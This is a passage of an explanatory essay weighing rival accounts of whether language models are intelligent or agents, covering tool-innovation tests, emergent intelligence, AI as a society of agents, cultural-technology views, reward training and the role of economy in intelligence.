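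In one tool problem, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. A ruler usually goes with a compass, but only the teapot has a suitable shape to trace. Children mostly chose the useful object in such problems, while the models did so less reliably. The models also did poorly at working out which objects switched on a machine. Yiu and her colleagues concluded that models were powerful imitation engines that did not innovate as children do.

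The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The paper's subtitle adds "(Yet)" to the claim that models cannot do these things, and developers have replaced the models several times since. The teapot problem has also been in print long enough for newer models to have trained on it. Games with unfamiliar rules are a harder test of discovery, and GPT-6 Astra did well on them in 2026. The distinction between passing on knowledge and discovering something new is still useful, but it separates people from models less clearly than it did.

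### Capability without intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. They accept that language models may have emergent capabilities, although they find the evidence incomplete, and they expect many of these capabilities to exceed human ones. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. In people, analogies often connect these coarse-grainings, so an idea from one field needs only a small change to work in another.

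Their example is the inverse square law, under which doubling the distance from a source cuts its effect to a quarter. Physicists have applied it to gravity, electric charge and sound. Someone who understands it for gravity already knows most of what they need to use it for charge.

A pocket calculator can do a great deal without being intelligent. Engineers have built efficient methods into it, including Taylor expansions, which approximate a function by adding up simpler terms, and Stirling's formula, which estimates the product of all whole numbers up to a given one. The calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but it can't draw an analogy between two of its methods or modify one to do something new. A gifted mathematician is often rather poor at arithmetic but can explain more and more with a few basic ideas. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", and suspect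 that language models do "more with more".

The comparison with a calculator is a little unfair to language models. A calculator's functions are fixed, while a language model can explain one method by analogy with another and write a program that combines them. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that text containing an analogy doesn't prove that the network reuses an abstraction, which is why they want evidence from inside it. That evidence is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic in language models depended on many narrow rules, as the comparison would suggest. But when Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside a model, its answers to several kinds of question changed, so at least some representations serve several purposes.

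Krakauer and colleagues also emphasise how quickly people learn from words. They cite research in which monkeys and humans learned two sets of arbitrary pairings by trial and error, and neurons in the hippocampus came to represent which set was in use. A person who was told the rule could form the same neural structure within minutes. They say that nobody has shown this in a language model. A prompt that states a new rule can change a model's behaviour at once. Researchers could test whether it also reorganises the network's activity in a comparable way.

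### Intelligence as a property of societies

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that looking for intelligence inside a single mind is the wrong way to start, because human intelligence is already collective. In this account, each of its great advances created a new social unit instead of a better individual brain. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and the paper describes the accounting system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

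They see language models as the next step, because their training data is the accumulated product of people thinking together. They expect AI to develop as a society of people and agents, and dismiss the idea of one enormous mind. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same, so the society would grow with the difficulty of the problem and shrink once it was solved.

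Such a society would need institutions. A court can function no matter who serves as judge, attorney or jury, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for agents. They think the usual method of alignment won't work for billions of agents because it relies on people correcting a model's answers, much as a parent corrects a child. They also want AI systems to check one another. For example, a labour department's system could audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias.

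Their case rests more on historical analogy than on measurement. Their evidence about what happens inside models comes from the society-of-thought study, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, and they overstate its conclusion. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' higher accuracy, although the experiments did not separate the effect of conversation from those of checking and persistence. The scribe is a good example of how a system can do something that none of its members understands. But a set of accounts does one job, and it would not count as intelligent under Krakauer and colleagues' definition.

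### One author on both sides

James Evans is an author of both the *Science* paper and the essay on the next intelligence explosion. The essay cites the earlier paper to support its claim that AI contains social intelligence in an external form. The two partly agree. Both treat a model as the condensed product of many people's thinking, and both recommend that computer scientists learn from the social sciences. The *Science* paper also suggested building "society-like" groups of models, in which different perspectives debate each other and may produce hybrids.

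But Farrell and colleagues also wrote that large models have no conception of truth and falsity, that they "simply sample and generate text and images", and that making them larger won't turn them into agents. A year later, Evans and colleagues described a debate inside every reasoning model and a future with vast numbers of socially intelligent minds, most of them non-biological.

One way to reconcile the two views is to distinguish a model from the system around it. A research institute might be an agent even though the library it uses is not. The *Science* paper is compatible with this distinction, since it accepts that some future AI systems could be more like agents. It is harder to reconcile with the idea of a society inside the model itself, because the books in a library don't interact with each other.

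Evans's former co-authors Farrell and Shalizi have not adopted his view. Two months after his essay appeared, they repeated that people who expect large models to develop motives of their own are miscategorizing them. The label "cultural technology" doesn't settle the matter, because it is broad. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, called the original idea too broad and set out four perspectives on it.

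### Whether reward adds anything to the record

If a model only summarises what people have written, it shouldn't contain anything missing from that record. The obvious objection is that models are also trained with rewards. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), a columnist typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model trained only to predict text. It continued the phrase with invented political history and never gave a name. Today's chatbots answer the question because developers trained them to follow instructions and then rewarded good answers. The columnist attributes almost all of current models' intelligent behaviour to this later training and considers it misleading to call them text predictors.

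The demonstration exaggerates the difference, since GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, as the columnist partly concedes. The opposing view is that later training only shifts the probabilities of things the model has already learned. There is a formula for this. A common form of reward training penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, and its ideal result is

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

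Here p is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts. A valid proof earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β = 0.1. The weight on valid proofs rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and after rescaling, the model succeeds 69% of the time.

Both sides can find support in this example. Reweighting can't produce an answer whose original probability was zero, so in a sense the proof was already in the model. But language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, including every theorem nobody has proved yet. The reward supplies the useful information by identifying which of those texts are correct.

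Farrell and colleagues have a good reply when the reward comes from human ratings. When tens of thousands of people rate a model's answers, their judgements become part of the record, and the model summarises a larger group of people. Shalizi adds that a developer can deliberately aim for a distribution that differs from the training text, and he thinks this has great potential. The reply is weaker when the reward comes from a proof checker or a game. People wrote the checker, but no person judged the particular answer, and perhaps nobody knew whether it was right.

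Evans and colleagues think reward training matters because models rewarded only for accuracy start to reason from several perspectives. They conclude that the models rediscover the social character of good reasoning. Alternatively, the models may have already been trained on millions of arguments and learned to use the format when it helped. By contrast, Krakauer and colleagues argue that training towards one benchmark after another adds capability but gives little reason to expect intelligence.

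Some systems have now proved open conjectures, so they can produce correct results that are missing from the cultural record, even if the ideas in the proofs are familiar. This is evidence that they do more than summarize that record. It doesn't show how much training with rewards contributed, because models trained purely by imitation can also outperform the people they imitate.

### Whether intelligence has to be economical

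Krakauer and colleagues' definition combines several kinds of economy, including low energy use, quick learning and a small number of ideas that explain a lot. These don't always go together. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with far less energy than a person needs, so energy use can't be the reason for ranking a mathematician above it. The calculator ranks lower because it can't reuse its methods on other kinds of problems.

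Energy is a difficult standard for language models too, because the result depends on what one counts. If training uses energy F and each answer uses energy c, the average energy per answer over n answers is F/n + c. F is enormous for a large model, but so is n if millions of people use it. A fair comparison with people might have to include the energy used during their years of schooling, and perhaps during the evolution of their brains.

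The columnist at The Argument judges models by what they get done, without considering how economically they do it. For example, Claude changed the code of a video game for her while she worked on something else. When the game crashed, Claude read the error message in a screenshot and fixed the fault. Someone who needs a working game has little reason to care how many parameters the model has.

Krakauer and colleagues reply that for every elegant method there is a brute-force one that gets the same results, so results alone can't show that a system understands anything. They add that brute force may be the only way to solve some problems, and that language models could be extremely useful for those.

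Efficiency is probably more useful as evidence of intelligence than as part of its definition. A system that masters an unfamiliar problem after a few attempts can't be working through a long list of stored answers. The kind of efficiency measured also has to match the claim. Astra completed most levels of its unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person who succeeded, but action counts don't measure the resources it used to choose each action.

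Including economy in the definition would also be a problem for the social view. A society of agents that keep copying themselves uses a lot of computation, and many groups of agents fail to beat a single agent with the same budget. Evans and colleagues regard intelligence as having many dimensions, so they could accept that a group scores badly on economy and well on others. They would still have to say which dimensions improve and how to measure them.

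### Whether a technology can also be an agent

Shalizi claims that language models don't have goals, even of the kind a thermostat has. He argues that telling a model to behave like an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He jokingly suggests one possible goal. If a model keeps writing for long enough, the prompt gradually stops affecting its output, which settles into the model's own long-run distribution of text, so one could say that the model is always trying to reach that distribution.

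The thermostat is an odd choice for this argument because it is a technology that Shalizi accepts has a goal of some kind. Being a technology therefore doesn't prevent something from having goals, so the disagreement has to be about what language models in particular can do.

Shalizi's description works well for a model that answers one question and stops, but less well for one that runs in a loop with tools, because a computer carries out some of the text it writes as commands. When Claude repaired the game, it acted, observed the result and corrected the fault, roughly as a thermostat does, but with a target that somebody had described in words. The columnist also claims that people will usually predict Claude's behaviour best by asking what a very smart, motivated person would do. That is Dennett's lenient standard for having goals. Farrell and colleagues would answer that people have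 always found it easy to think in terms of agents, and that chatbots are the successors of characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Their answer explains why an agent might appear to be there when it isn't, but it doesn't account for the repair, which a fictional character couldn't have made.

Farrell and colleagues also warn against treating markets and states as agents, whereas Evans and colleagues write that a corporation or state "acts with collective agency". Under List and Pettit's conditions for group agency, some institutions qualify and others don't. A company can adopt a position through its board and act on it. The tin market has no procedure for adopting a position, however well its prices coordinate people. Both are social technologies, but only the company is plausibly an agent. A language model that answers a single question is more like the market, while a group of agents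 with shared records and a way to make decisions is more like the company.

Early AI research offers an example of a tool whose parts were agents. By January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program called Logic Theorist, but their computer had not arrived. As Simon recalled in a memoir that Shalizi quotes, they wrote the program's components on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one routine or supplied the contents of one memory when called on, and together they proved theorems. They all had goals of their own, but the goal of proving a theorem came from the cards. Simon thought them no more responsible for the proofs than the slave boy whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem in Plato's *Meno*.
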